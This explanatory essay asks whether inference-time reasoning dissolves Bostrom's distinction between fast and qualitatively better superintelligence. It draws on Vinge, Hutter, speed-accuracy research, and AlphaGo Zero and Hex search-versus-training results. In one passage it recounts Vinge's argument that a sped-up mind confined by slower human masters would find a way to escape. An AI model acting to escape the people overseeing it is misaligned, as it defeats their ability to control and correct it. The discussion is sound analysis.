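# Does Inference-Time Reasoning Erase the Difference Between Faster and Better Minds?

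## Faster minds, better minds, and models that think before they answer

A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every domain they care about. Writers usually distinguish two ways a machine could become one. It could think much as humans do but faster, or it could think better and do intellectual work that humans cannot do at all. The difference affects how quickly AI might surpass human abilities and what kinds of limits it could face. The distinction has become harder to draw because, since 2024, AI companies have released language models that answer hard questions more accurately when they write more text before answering. If more time to think can improve the quality of thought in this way, speed alone may be enough to make a machine superintelligent.

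### Three forms of superintelligence

The vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a philosopher's study of what machines beyond the human level might be like and how they might arise. Bostrom uses "speed superintelligence" for a system that does what a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times biological speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had earlier used the term "weak superintelligence" for human minds that are sped up but otherwise unchanged.

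A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any present system. Firms and academic fields are collectives, but they fall well short of this standard. As an example that would meet it, Bostrom imagines a planet with Earth's communications technology and a million times its population, where some 700,000 scientists of Newton's or Einstein's calibre would be alive at once. He adds that such a collective could become a single mind of the third form if its members became tightly enough integrated, so his categories were never sharply separate.

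That third form is quality superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". The definition uses the idea it should explain, and he concedes that the concept is murky because nobody has met a mind of higher quality than the human range. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, offers a more workable definition of quality superintelligence as a system that can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, whether or not it is faster at the tasks they can do.

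Bostrom explains the idea with two analogies, the first of which is to animals. Chimpanzees and dolphins lack complex language, plan poorly over long periods and have little capacity for abstract reasoning, and he argues that neither slowness nor isolation fully explains this. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than humans do. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies and humans have trained chimpanzees intensively, but neither ants nor chimpanzees have developed anything like human abilities. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have most of those abilities. He concludes that the difference lies in the architecture of the human brain, and that a quality superintelligence would surpass human intelligence roughly as much as human intelligence surpasses that of elephants or chimpanzees.

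The hunter-gatherer example is the weakest part of this argument. Bostrom admits in a note that an isolated band may still use a language and tools developed by a much larger population, and that its ancestors form a collective intelligence. The reading group made the same point, arguing that if the human advantage were merely an unusual talent for accumulating knowledge from others, isolated bands might look just as capable as they do.

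His second analogy is with people who have a narrow cognitive deficit. Someone with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune but performs normally in most other respects. Such a person evidently lacks some specialised circuitry rather than general processing power. Bostrom suggests that there may also be talents no human has, and that a system with no more computing power than a brain might gain enormously from having them. One participant in the reading group offered an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a "codic cortex" that would be dedicated to modelling the behaviour of computer code. On this picture, quality does not depend on the amount of computation, so two systems could do equal amounts of work per second and differ greatly in what they understand.

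In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) suggest keeping a general AI safe by restricting its memory and processing power to about human levels. A cap on operations per second would rule out speed superintelligence. But they point out that a machine held to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent, so its software needs limits as well as its hardware.

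### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three forms by their direct and indirect reach. A system's direct reach is what it can do itself, and its indirect reach also includes what it can do by first building another system. The three forms have equal indirect reach because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, provided that it can eventually build some form of superintelligence. The three forms are still closer to one another than humanity is to any of them, because each could create the others sooner than humans could create any of them.

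Direct reach is harder to rank because it depends heavily on how fast the fast mind is and how good the better one is. Other things being equal, Bostrom expects speed superintelligence to excel at long series of steps that must happen in order, and collective superintelligence to excel at work that divides into independent parts. He calls quality superintelligence the most capable "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that are, for all practical purposes, beyond the other two. Such problems would tend to have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that could be checked separately. They might require concepts too deep for humans to find or use. His example is Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, which perhaps could not be written by an office building full of hacks, even though one genius could write it.

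He is less firm about the limits of speed than about the limits of adding more minds. Shortly after placing these problems beyond speed superintelligence, he allows that a speed superintelligence might "perhaps" solve some that defeat a loose collective. In a note to the following chapter, he goes further and says that the line between speed and quality is blurred anyway for AI systems not modelled on the brain. An emulation keeps the same human way of thinking when it runs faster, but a language model has no fixed amount of thought per question.

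### How a language model uses time

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which performs arithmetic on the output of the layer below. The top of the stack gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that govern this arithmetic, and they do not change while the model answers. Researchers call the computation used to answer inference-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

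A given model does roughly the same amount of computation for each new token, whether the token is part of a greeting or a proof. A model that must answer in its next token therefore has only one pass through its layers to find the answer. A chain of thought removes this restriction by having the model first write intermediate text, such as a partial sum or a list of cases. The model then reads this text as part of its input, so later passes can build on the results of earlier ones. At first, users could get this behaviour by asking a model to work step by step. A reasoning model is a language model trained to do this at length, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the patterns of text that led to correct answers more likely. Reasoning models often check their own work and abandon an approach that is failing.

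A long chain of thought is serial compute because each token depends on those before it. Extra hardware can't let the model write the thousandth token before the first. Parallel compute consists of steps that can run at the same time, such as most of the arithmetic inside a layer. Separate attempts at the same question can also run in parallel, although someone or something must then choose among the answers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls these two ways of adding computation depth and breadth. It lists both as ways to speed up a machine's "thinking" and counts them as a major advantage over biological minds, even if the returns diminish.

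Depth corresponds fairly well to Bostrom's speed superintelligence. Breadth corresponds to his collective superintelligence only when it comes from many agents working side by side, because he excludes parallel arithmetic inside a single mind. Sixteen copies of a model working on one problem therefore resemble a small collective, but the thousands of simultaneous multiplications inside each copy don't make that copy a collective.

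### Four things called speed

People who call a model fast may mean any of four quantities. Tokens per second is the rate at which text appears. Elapsed time is how long the user waits for the finished answer. The number of dependent steps is the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the previous step's result. Total computation is all the arithmetic, serial and parallel, and largely determines the cost.

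An invented example shows how far they can diverge. A large model with 80 billion parameters in 80 layers answers a question directly in 200 tokens. A small reasoning model with 8 billion parameters in 40 layers writes 8,000 tokens in all. Each layer counts as one dependent step. Each token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter, a common rule of thumb that leaves out the computation needed to look back over earlier text. The third row shows the large model producing 16 separate answers at once on 16 times the hardware.

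| | Tokens per second | Elapsed time | Dependent steps | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, direct answer | 100 | 2 seconds | 16,000 | 32 trillion operations |
| Small model, long chain of thought | 400 | 20 seconds | 320,000 | 128 trillion operations |
| Large model, 16 answers at once | 100 for each answer | 2 seconds | 16,000 | 512 trillion operations |

The small model writes four times as fast as the large one but takes ten times as long to answer. It uses a tenth as much computation per token but four times as much for the whole answer. Generating 16 answers in parallel takes no longer than generating one, and each line of reasoning is no longer, but it uses by far the most computation.

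Comparisons with humans usually concern elapsed time, and machines have plenty of it to spare. If a person needs an hour for the same question, the small model could write 180 times as much as it did and still finish within the hour. A reasoning model gives up some of its speed advantage over humans to be more accurate, whereas Bostrom's emulation is as accurate as a human and uses the whole advantage to finish sooner.

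Claims about machine speed can also rest on steps that must each wait for the one before. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, notes that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. It argues that even if imitating one neural spike took a thousand switches in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a human. This estimate describes what present hardware physically permits, and gives little indication of how long any actual model takes over a problem. The page treats improvements in the quality of an AI's cognition as a further advantage.

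### Three versions of the claim

Someone who says that reasoning models have dissolved the difference between faster and better minds may be making any of three claims.

One argument against the distinction is that both kinds of mind can eventually solve the same problems. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute anything that is computable at all. Bostrom grants that an average person with endless scrap paper and time could carry out its steps by hand. A participant in the reading group inferred that a quality superintelligence would seem to be just a radically faster human. Bostrom replies that what matters is what a mind can do with finite memory and in reasonable time. A person with an IQ of 85 could learn to operate a Turing machine but would still, for practical purposes, be unable to develop general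 relativity. Another participant doubted that time was the only obstacle, since a monkey with an absurdly fast computer might want unlimited bananas and have no idea what program would get them.

A more practical claim is that extra thinking time improves quality at a usable rate. That rate is the amount of extra inference-time compute that gives the same gain as a stated increase in training compute or model size. To be usable, it has to be low enough that somebody could afford the compute and wait for the answer, and the gains have to continue far enough to matter. The reading group argued over this claim too. One participant held that greater speed shortens every task smoothly, while greater quality can make the time for certain tasks drop suddenly, as when someone finds an algorithm that guarantees a closer approximation than the old one could. Someone replied that speed can look like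 quality, because an experimenter who runs more trials lowers the error rate without having any better ideas.

The last claim is that people forecasting takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, no longer need to distinguish faster minds from better ones. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) reaches this conclusion by definition. It argues that a general AI could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, so general AI and superintelligence are the same thing and takeoff must be abrupt. Genewein and colleagues also combine speed and quality, but they set a much more demanding test. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They chose these terms so that the experts could not first build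 a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, which limits the comparison to what Bostrom calls direct reach. But the reading group participant who had defended the distinction thought it really important for judging whether a fast takeoff is plausible. He or she wanted to know how much of the ordinary progress in machine learning had come from better methods, and how much from faster computers running methods that had once taken too much computation to tune.

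Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Two minds might eventually solve the same problems, but one might take too long to be useful. Even if a little extra thinking time greatly improved a system's work, forecasters might still have to track both speed and quality, because a system that thinks longer to do better work also finishes later. Each of the following cases tests all three claims.

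## A dog's mind run at very high speed

Vernor Vinge illustrated the difference between faster and better minds with a thought experiment about a dog. It appears in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), in a discussion of whether people could safely confine a superhuman machine. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that they could, while still examining and using its results. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to the outside, by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He had little doubt that the readers would find a way to escape over some years of their own time.

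Vinge called this kind of sped-up human mind weakly superhuman. He expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which it would experience as tens of thousands of years. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed, though he found it hard to say precisely what. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would ever produce human insight, plainly expecting the answer to be no. He complained that many speculations about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and he thought the strong kind was a better guide to the future.

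The example is persuasive because few people think a dog would learn algebra if it only had more time. But it appeals to intuition rather than evidence, and another passage in the same essay supports the opposite view. There Vinge describes the human advantage over animals largely as one of speed. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds to bring a change as radical as the step from the lower animals to humans. On this account, a large enough difference in speed would amount to a difference in kind. However, people are faster in this comparison because they use a better method, which a dog would not acquire just by thinking faster.

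Vinge also mentions the reverse case, although he considered it far-fetched. People might build a human-equivalent mind on weak hardware if they were willing to let it run slowly.

### Who supplies the program?

According to the universality objection from the reading group on Bostrom's book, any better mind is only a faster one, because a person with enough paper and time could work through its program by hand and get the same answers.

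A person can follow written instructions and a dog can't, but it is hard to believe that all minds that can follow arbitrary instructions are equal except in speed. In a note in *Forms of Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a trainer might conceivably teach a particularly gifted and docile chimpanzee to operate a Turing machine. By this formal criterion, the chimpanzee would then be Einstein's equal except in speed, so the criterion must leave out most of what people mean by intelligence.

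The objection leaves out the choice of program. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant distinguished an agent who could do any intellectual task by following the right procedure from an agent who can work out which procedure to follow. Most people could operate a Turing machine if someone told them how, but it is not obvious that they could work this out for themselves. A clerk who works through a genius's program by hand contributes patience, while the ideas come from the program. The objection therefore shows that a slow mind can run a good program, but not that a fast mind will come up with one.

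The clerk could try to find the program by running every possible program, shortest first, until one gave the right answer. But the number of possible programs doubles with each added bit, and the clerk would need some way to recognise the right answer.

People also make mistakes. A participant who had once emulated a Turing machine for a class thought that even a massive team would struggle to do it. Someone who gets one step in twenty wrong has only a 0.6 per cent chance of completing 100 steps correctly. Others replied that people could organise the work to withstand errors. If the clerk does each step five times and accepts the majority result, the chance of a correct run rises to about 89 per cent. This takes five times the work, which a faster mind could easily do. But the calculation assumes that mistakes are random, and a clerk who has misunderstood a rule will get the same wrong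 result all five times.

Memory is a further difficulty, because the argument assumes an endless supply of paper. A clerk who writes one symbol a second produces about 32 million symbols in a year. A mind a million times faster could fill some ten billion pages in that time, and would then have to find what it needed in them. Memory inside the head is far smaller. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks of information, and he suggests that a mind with more of it might intuitively grasp some relationships that people can only work out by laborious calculation. He also notes that a brain emulation with a fixed memory would eventually have to forget one thing for each new thing it learned. Vinge thought that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person, a point that a faster mind would reach sooner.

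### When the required time grows exponentially

A clerk who has the right kind of program, makes no errors and has plenty of paper may still run out of time. Imagine a puzzle with 100 switches and 100 lamps. Flipping a switch changes a fixed set of lamps, turning off those that are on and turning on those that are off. The aim is to find a setting of the switches that lights every lamp.

The simplest program tries every setting. Each added switch doubles the number of settings, so 100 switches have 2^100 settings, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Someone who tries one setting a second can finish a puzzle with 24 switches in about 200 days. A mind a million times faster can finish one with 44 switches in about the same time, a gain of only 20 switches, because 2^20 is roughly a million. The faster mind could need 40 quadrillion years for the full 100-switch puzzle.

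Someone who knows some algebra can solve it much sooner. Flipping a switch twice has no effect, so it only matters whether each switch is on or off, and each lamp gives one equation about which switches to use. Eliminating the unknowns one at a time takes roughly 100^3, or a million, steps. At one step a second, the slow mind finishes in less than 12 days, when the fast one has hardly started.

A fast human mind could stop trying settings and spend a subjective century working out algebra, which humans once invented at ordinary speed. Speed can make up for a poor method to the extent that the mind can use its extra time to find a better one. Vinge's intuition is that a dog's mind would not find a better method however much time it had.

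Some problems have no known practical shortcut. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, an analysis of what it would mean for intelligence to increase without limit, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) uses chess as an example. A program could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end of the game, but Hutter calls this computationally infeasible in our universe. He then adds that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. In games like these even a better mind must approximate, but it approximates better in the time available.

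Both kinds of mind can therefore eventually solve the same problems only if they have the right program, enough memory and unlimited time. Even then, extra time may improve the quality of their answers too slowly to be practical.

### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

Hutter asks what changes when computing power increases. He treats a mind as an agent that receives observations from an environment and acts on it. Suppose that the agent performs c operations a second and the environment supplies k observations a second. The agent can then spend c/k operations on each observation. (The symbols are added here for clarity; the argument is Hutter's.)

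If an agent and its environment both run s times faster, the ratio of their speeds stays the same, and so does every decision the agent makes. The speedup has no net effect except relative to an outside clock. The inhabitants of a virtual world sped up in this way could notice it only by looking out at the real world, which would seem to have slowed down. For Vinge's dog, a thousand years in a world sped up as much as its mind would be the same as a thousand ordinary dog years, except that they would take less time by an outside clock.

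If the agent speeds up but its environment does not, it can spend sc/k operations on each observation. Hutter expects it to become more reflective and make better decisions, since thinking about observations is a key part of intelligence. But it also receives less information per unit of its own time. A dog whose mind ran at a million times normal speed would wait more than eleven days of its own time for each second to pass in an ordinary garden. Hutter thinks there might be a limit to what an agent can do with so little information, although he calls this much less clear than the corresponding limit for an agent with too much information.

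Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing the agent down, and it gives the agent too much information. Hutter's example is a worker whose colleagues are very slow. The worker would get more done if they replied sooner, and would make decisions that were better informed but less carefully reasoned. There must be some limit to how much information a mind with fixed computing power can process or even search through.

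Whether a faster agent counts as more intelligent depends partly on whose clock we use. The faster agent makes more intelligent decisions by the environment's clock, but by its own clock it makes decisions with more thought and less information. Hutter also asks whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both always give the same output for the same input. He doesn't answer directly, but having just argued that faster hardware need not mean more intelligence, he suggests that the same could be true of faster software.

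Anytime algorithms make it hard to draw a sharp boundary between speed and quality. These programs have an answer ready whenever the user stops them, and they generally improve it if they can keep running. A route planner, for example, might find a passable route in a second and spend the next minute shortening it. A faster machine does more of this computation before any fixed deadline, so it generally produces a better answer.

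Hutter adds that the improvement often stops. In simple, well-defined settings, usually search and planning, some of these algorithms reach the best possible answer if they have unlimited computation. In more realistic settings, usually those that involve learning, they level off below the best, and more computation then helps only if someone changes the algorithm. He names one exception, AIXI, a theoretical agent that would make optimal decisions in any situation if it had infinite computation. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it offers little help to a real machine that has stopped improving.

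He concludes that drawing a clear boundary between speed and intelligence is "non-trivial", not that there is no difference. Later in the paper, he says that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster, and dogs more intelligent than worms, even if nobody can say exactly why.

Hutter also considers whether quality might have an upper limit. He takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He uses a formal measure that scores every agent between zero and one by averaging its expected performance over all environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score. In a world with only noughts and crosses, many players could reach the top score, and they could then differ only in speed and in the information they had. If human intelligence were already near its limit, superintelligences would differ from humans mostly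 in speed and information. Hutter doubts that it is, but says he can't rule it out.

The scale matters too. Suppose I is a chess program's score on a scale from zero to one. Hutter points out that one could report 1/(1 − I) instead. An improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 would then become one from 10 to 100, and the score would grow without bound as the program approached perfect play. He finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but neither scale establishes how much better one mind is than another. A claim that some amount of thinking time has doubled a system's intelligence means little without a stated scale and set of tasks.

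### A curve with a rate and a ceiling

*Superintelligence 5* proposes comparing different ways of increasing intelligence by plotting how much each improves performance on a given task. In finding a fact on the internet, a person sped up tenfold would take a tenth of the time, while ten people working in parallel would be only slightly faster than one. It is less clear what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's intelligence by ten.

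Psychologists had been drawing curves of accuracy against time for decades. The trade-off between the two is very general. According to Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, a review of the research, it appears in the choices of insects, rodents and primates. In 1977 the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren argued that researchers should measure the whole curve and not just one response time and one level of accuracy. As *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task reveals multiple contributions* recounts, he expected a typical curve to have an initial delay during which people do no better than chance, a steep rise, and a ceiling that longer response times do not raise. A common equation for it is

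accuracy = L(1 − exp(−r(t − d))) for times t later than d, and zero before then.

L is the ceiling, r is the rate at which accuracy approaches it, and d is the delay. Accuracy here is usually a score that is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling correct items from incorrect ones. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*, a study of how people respond to the position of a stimulus, describes a common way to collect the data. Participants see something on a screen, wait for a tone, and then must respond within 300 milliseconds. By changing when the tone sounds, the experimenter controls how long they have to think.

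Two hypothetical minds work on the same set of problems, with accuracy scored from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). Both have a delay of one minute. The quick mind has a rate of 1 per minute and a ceiling of 60, while the deep mind has a rate of 0.2 per minute and a ceiling of 90.

| Time allowed | Quick mind (r = 1, L = 60) | Deep mind (r = 0.2, L = 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 38 | 16 |
| 3 minutes | 52 | 30 |
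| 6 minutes | 60 | 57 |
| 11 minutes | 60 | 78 |
| 31 minutes | 60 | 90 |

The quick mind's curve rises quickly and then flattens. The deep mind's curve climbs slowly, crosses the other after about six and a half minutes, and levels off much higher. Someone who tested both minds only at three minutes would pick the wrong one for any job that allowed half an hour. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, a study of memory in language processing, combines rate and delay into a single measure of speed, 1/r + d, which is the time a mind takes to reach about 63 per cent of its own ceiling. That time is two minutes for the quick mind and six for the deep one, and it doesn't show how high either ceiling is.

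A mind that runs s times faster reaches at time t the accuracy it would otherwise have reached at time st. Substituting st for t in the equation gives L(1 − exp(−sr(t − d/s))), so the rate is multiplied by s, the delay is divided by s, and the ceiling L does not change. Running the quick mind a thousand times faster would make its curve almost vertical, but it would still level off at 60. In these terms, Vinge's claim is that a dog's ceiling is zero for problems that need human insight. The universality objection is that every mind has the same ceiling if it has long enough. A forecaster who knew only how much faster a machine would run could predict its rate and delay but would still need to find out its ceiling.

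The formula can't settle which of them is right, because it has a ceiling built in. Experimenters fit it to simple judgements made soon after a stimulus appears, and a curve that looks flat over that period could start to rise again if the participants had a week and a notebook. A person who learns a better method halfway through a problem has in effect moved to a different curve. L is therefore the ceiling for a given mind using given methods on a given task, and the larger dispute depends on whether more time can raise it.

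Wickelgren distinguished two ways of obtaining the curve. Researchers can set deadlines or reward speed, or they can sort one experiment's responses by how long they took. Sorting can mislead when the questions differ in difficulty. People may take longest on the hardest questions and still get many of them wrong, which would make extra thinking look harmful even if it helped on every question.

### Human tests with and without a time limit

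The same question arises when we test people's abilities. A pure speed test uses items so easy that almost everyone would eventually get them right, and the score is the number each person finishes. A pure power test uses increasingly difficult items and has no time limit, so the score reflects the level each person can reach. Many familiar tests mix the two, because their time limits stop some people who would have solved more items.

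When psychologists analyse how people's scores on many tests vary together, they generally find that speed on simple tasks and the ability to solve hard problems are distinct. Quick people tend to do better on hard problems, but plenty of people are strong in one and ordinary in the other. Mental speed also tends to correlate more strongly with reasoning scores when the reasoning test has a time limit, as one would expect if the limit made it partly a test of speed.

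These results support distinguishing r from L when describing people, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if one person sped up. A correlation across people could arise because whatever makes some brains quick also makes them better in other ways. People also differ in speed by far less than the factors of a thousand or a million that writers on superintelligence discuss. Even a test without a time limit usually ends within hours, so it can't show whether someone who gave up on a problem would have solved it after a year of learning the mathematics it required.

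## Board-game programs that trade training for search

Researchers can change one setting to make a game-playing program examine more positions before each move, without changing its training. They can then measure how much better it plays in games against other programs. Psychologists can't do the equivalent experiment of running a person's mind at a thousand times its normal speed. Board games therefore gave researchers some of their first figures for how far extra thinking time can replace training. The main results date from 2017 and 2021. Later researchers tested them in other games and looked for the same trade-off in language models.

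### A network that judges and a search that looks ahead

IBM's Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on search. It evaluated over 100 million positions a second and used handwritten rules to decide which lines to drop. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025), DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go in 2016 while evaluating far fewer positions. Its neural networks had learned to suggest promising moves and judge positions, so it could ignore most of the bad lines.

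AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, used a single network for both jobs. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a network that takes in the board and its recent history. In one pass, it outputs a probability for each possible move and a value that estimates who will win. A program could stop there and play the move with the highest probability.

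AlphaGo Zero instead uses the network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. For each move in the tree, the program stores the network's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions reached through that move. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q + U, where U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). The bonus directs the search towards moves with a high P and shrinks as visits accumulate. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position once and supplies probabilities for the next moves. The program then adds one to each N along the path and updates each Q.

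In a simplified example, the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3. Values run from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), both averages start at zero, and U is P/(1 + N). The first simulation takes A, and the network values the new position at 0.1. A now scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which still beats B's 0.3, so the second simulation also goes through A. It searches one move deeper, reaches a strong reply by the opponent and returns −0.3. A's average drops to −0.1 and its score to 0.1. The third simulation therefore tries B and returns 0.4, which raises B's score to 0.55 and puts it ahead of A, the move the network initially rated higher.

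During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then chose a move, favouring those it had visited most in the simulations.

### The exchange rate in Hex

In his 2021 paper *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones measured how far search could replace training in the game of Hex. Hex players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, which extends AlphaGo Zero's method to other games. The larger networks were both deeper and wider. He rated the agents on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

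*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts that ratings rose with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope on every board size. An agent with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two games in three. Larger boards required more compute for the same standard of play, but the increase was predictable, so researchers could use experiments on small boards to forecast results on larger ones.

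Jones also varied how much the agents searched when they played. He found that each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth as much search. If a rating rises by a points for each tenfold increase in training compute and by b points for each tenfold increase in search, an agent with a tenth of the training compute needs 10^(a/b) times as much search to reach the same rating. Jones's figure corresponds to a/b of about 1.18, since 10^1.18 is roughly 15.

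By this rule, a program trained with one hundredth of its rival's compute is two tenfold steps behind and needs 15 × 15 = 225 times as much search to catch up. If the rival examines 64 positions before each move, the weaker program must examine 14,400. If the rival takes one second per move and both programs run equally fast, the weaker one takes nearly four minutes. Running the weaker program on a computer 225 times faster would remove the delay, and an observer who saw only the moves and how long they took could not tell which program had the better judgement.

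However, search probably can't make up for a hundredfold shortfall in training. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) replicated and extended the Hex experiments for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that ratings follow an S-curve in both training and search, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Once the search curve flattens, b approaches zero and the search needed to replace a given amount of training grows without limit. Search could make up for at most about a 40-fold shortfall in training (1.6 orders of magnitude).

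The rate also changed with the standard of play. Among weak agents, cutting training by a factor of 10 required about 40 times as much search. Among strong agents, cutting training by a factor of 40 required only about 13 times as much search, or roughly 5 times as much for each factor of 10. Jones's figure of 15 lies between these rates and is best read as an average over the agents he tested. Close to perfect play, agents could no longer trade training for search, because only one combination of the two worked. Larger networks alone weren't enough to come within about 500 Elo points of perfect play; the agents also needed more search.

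As with Hutter's perfect chess player, unlimited search would let all these programs eventually solve the same problems. But Villalobos and Atkinson's curves flatten long before any real search reaches that point, and even on a 9×9 board, being equal in theory does little to help a badly trained program.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar but weaker trends in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate part of the board after each move. By their figures, an agent with twice its opponent's training compute should win about 59 per cent of games, compared with about 71 per cent when their formula is fitted to Jones's data. They don't know the reason for the difference, but suggest that the games or the network designs might explain it.

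They also gave fully trained Connect Four agents equal computation for each move. Small networks need less computation to evaluate a position, so the smallest agents could examine up to a hundred times as many positions as the largest. Larger networks generally played better despite examining fewer positions, until they needed so much computation that they could hardly search at all. With a larger budget, networks could grow larger before reaching this limit.

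Recent chess programs still gain from more search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a fixed network playing a fixed opponent scored 0.318 with 200 tree visits per move and 0.748 with 1,600, where 0.5 is an even match. Over the better-measured part of the range, each doubling of search added about 81 Elo points. Even at 600 visits, the program chose the same move as a 10,000-visit search in only 72.4 per cent of positions.

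### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

The best-known comparison of a network with and without search comes from Silver and colleagues' tests of AlphaGo Zero. They rated it against earlier versions of AlphaGo, giving every full program five seconds per move. The network without search played whichever move it gave the highest probability.

| Program | Thinking before each move | Elo rating |
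|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's bare network | One pass through the network | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Search on 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Search on 48 of Google's AI chips | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Search on 4 of Google's AI chips | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Search on 4 of Google's AI chips | 5,185 |

Search raised the same network's rating by 2,130 points. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the bare network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. That gap is too large to measure by playing the two against each other. Neumann and Gros point out that even at 1,200 points the weaker player wins only about one game in a thousand, so an accurate estimate needs a very large number of games. The exact figure therefore depends on results against players of intermediate strength, but the gap is almost certainly enormous.

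Better network design also made a large difference. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games and gave each the same search and five seconds per move. Using a newer type of network, called a residual network, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the move and value predictions in one network added about 600 more, partly because it ran more efficiently but mostly, they thought, because learning each task helped with the other. This is a small-scale example of Bostrom's point about brains, that architecture can matter separately from the amount of computation.

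AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. For every position in every game, the program stored the probabilities its search had produced, called π, and the eventual winner, z. Training then adjusted the network's parameters θ so that its own probabilities p moved closer to π and its value v moved closer to z. The quantity to minimise was

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

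The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalises low probabilities for moves that the search favoured. The third keeps the parameters small, which reduces overfitting to the training examples. The updated network then guided the search in a new round of games, and the results of those games and searches became the next training targets.

Suppose the search in the earlier example gives move B 1,200 of its 1,600 visits. The training target for B is then 0.75, although the network had given it only 0.3. After training, the network will tend to favour B in one pass, before any search. It may also favour similar moves in positions it has never seen. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that search finds a strong move in one position without producing anything that carries over to others, whereas a network can generalise. The next search starts with a better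 network and can use its simulations to explore lines of play that the last one never reached. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) independently developed the same kind of loop, known as expert iteration.

In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. The program in the table came from a second run, with a larger network, which played 29 million games in 40 days. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's account for general readers, says that each round improved the network slightly, and that the improved network then produced better games for the next round of training.

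Most of the computation in this kind of training is search. For every parameter update, the agents in Neumann and Gros's experiments ran their networks about 2,000 times to choose moves. Trading training for search in Hex therefore largely means replacing search done in earlier games with search done during the current one. The earlier search has the advantage that the network can reuse what it learned from it in every later game.

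Speed and quality look different within any one version of AlphaGo Zero, because fast judgement and slow search are separate and more search can't improve the network's judgement. The difference is harder to see across versions, because a later network can find at once what an earlier one could find only by searching. A faster computer speeds up this process by playing more games in a day. In Bostrom's terms, the program improves its indirect reach by helping to build its successor, while each version's direct reach still depends on its network and search.

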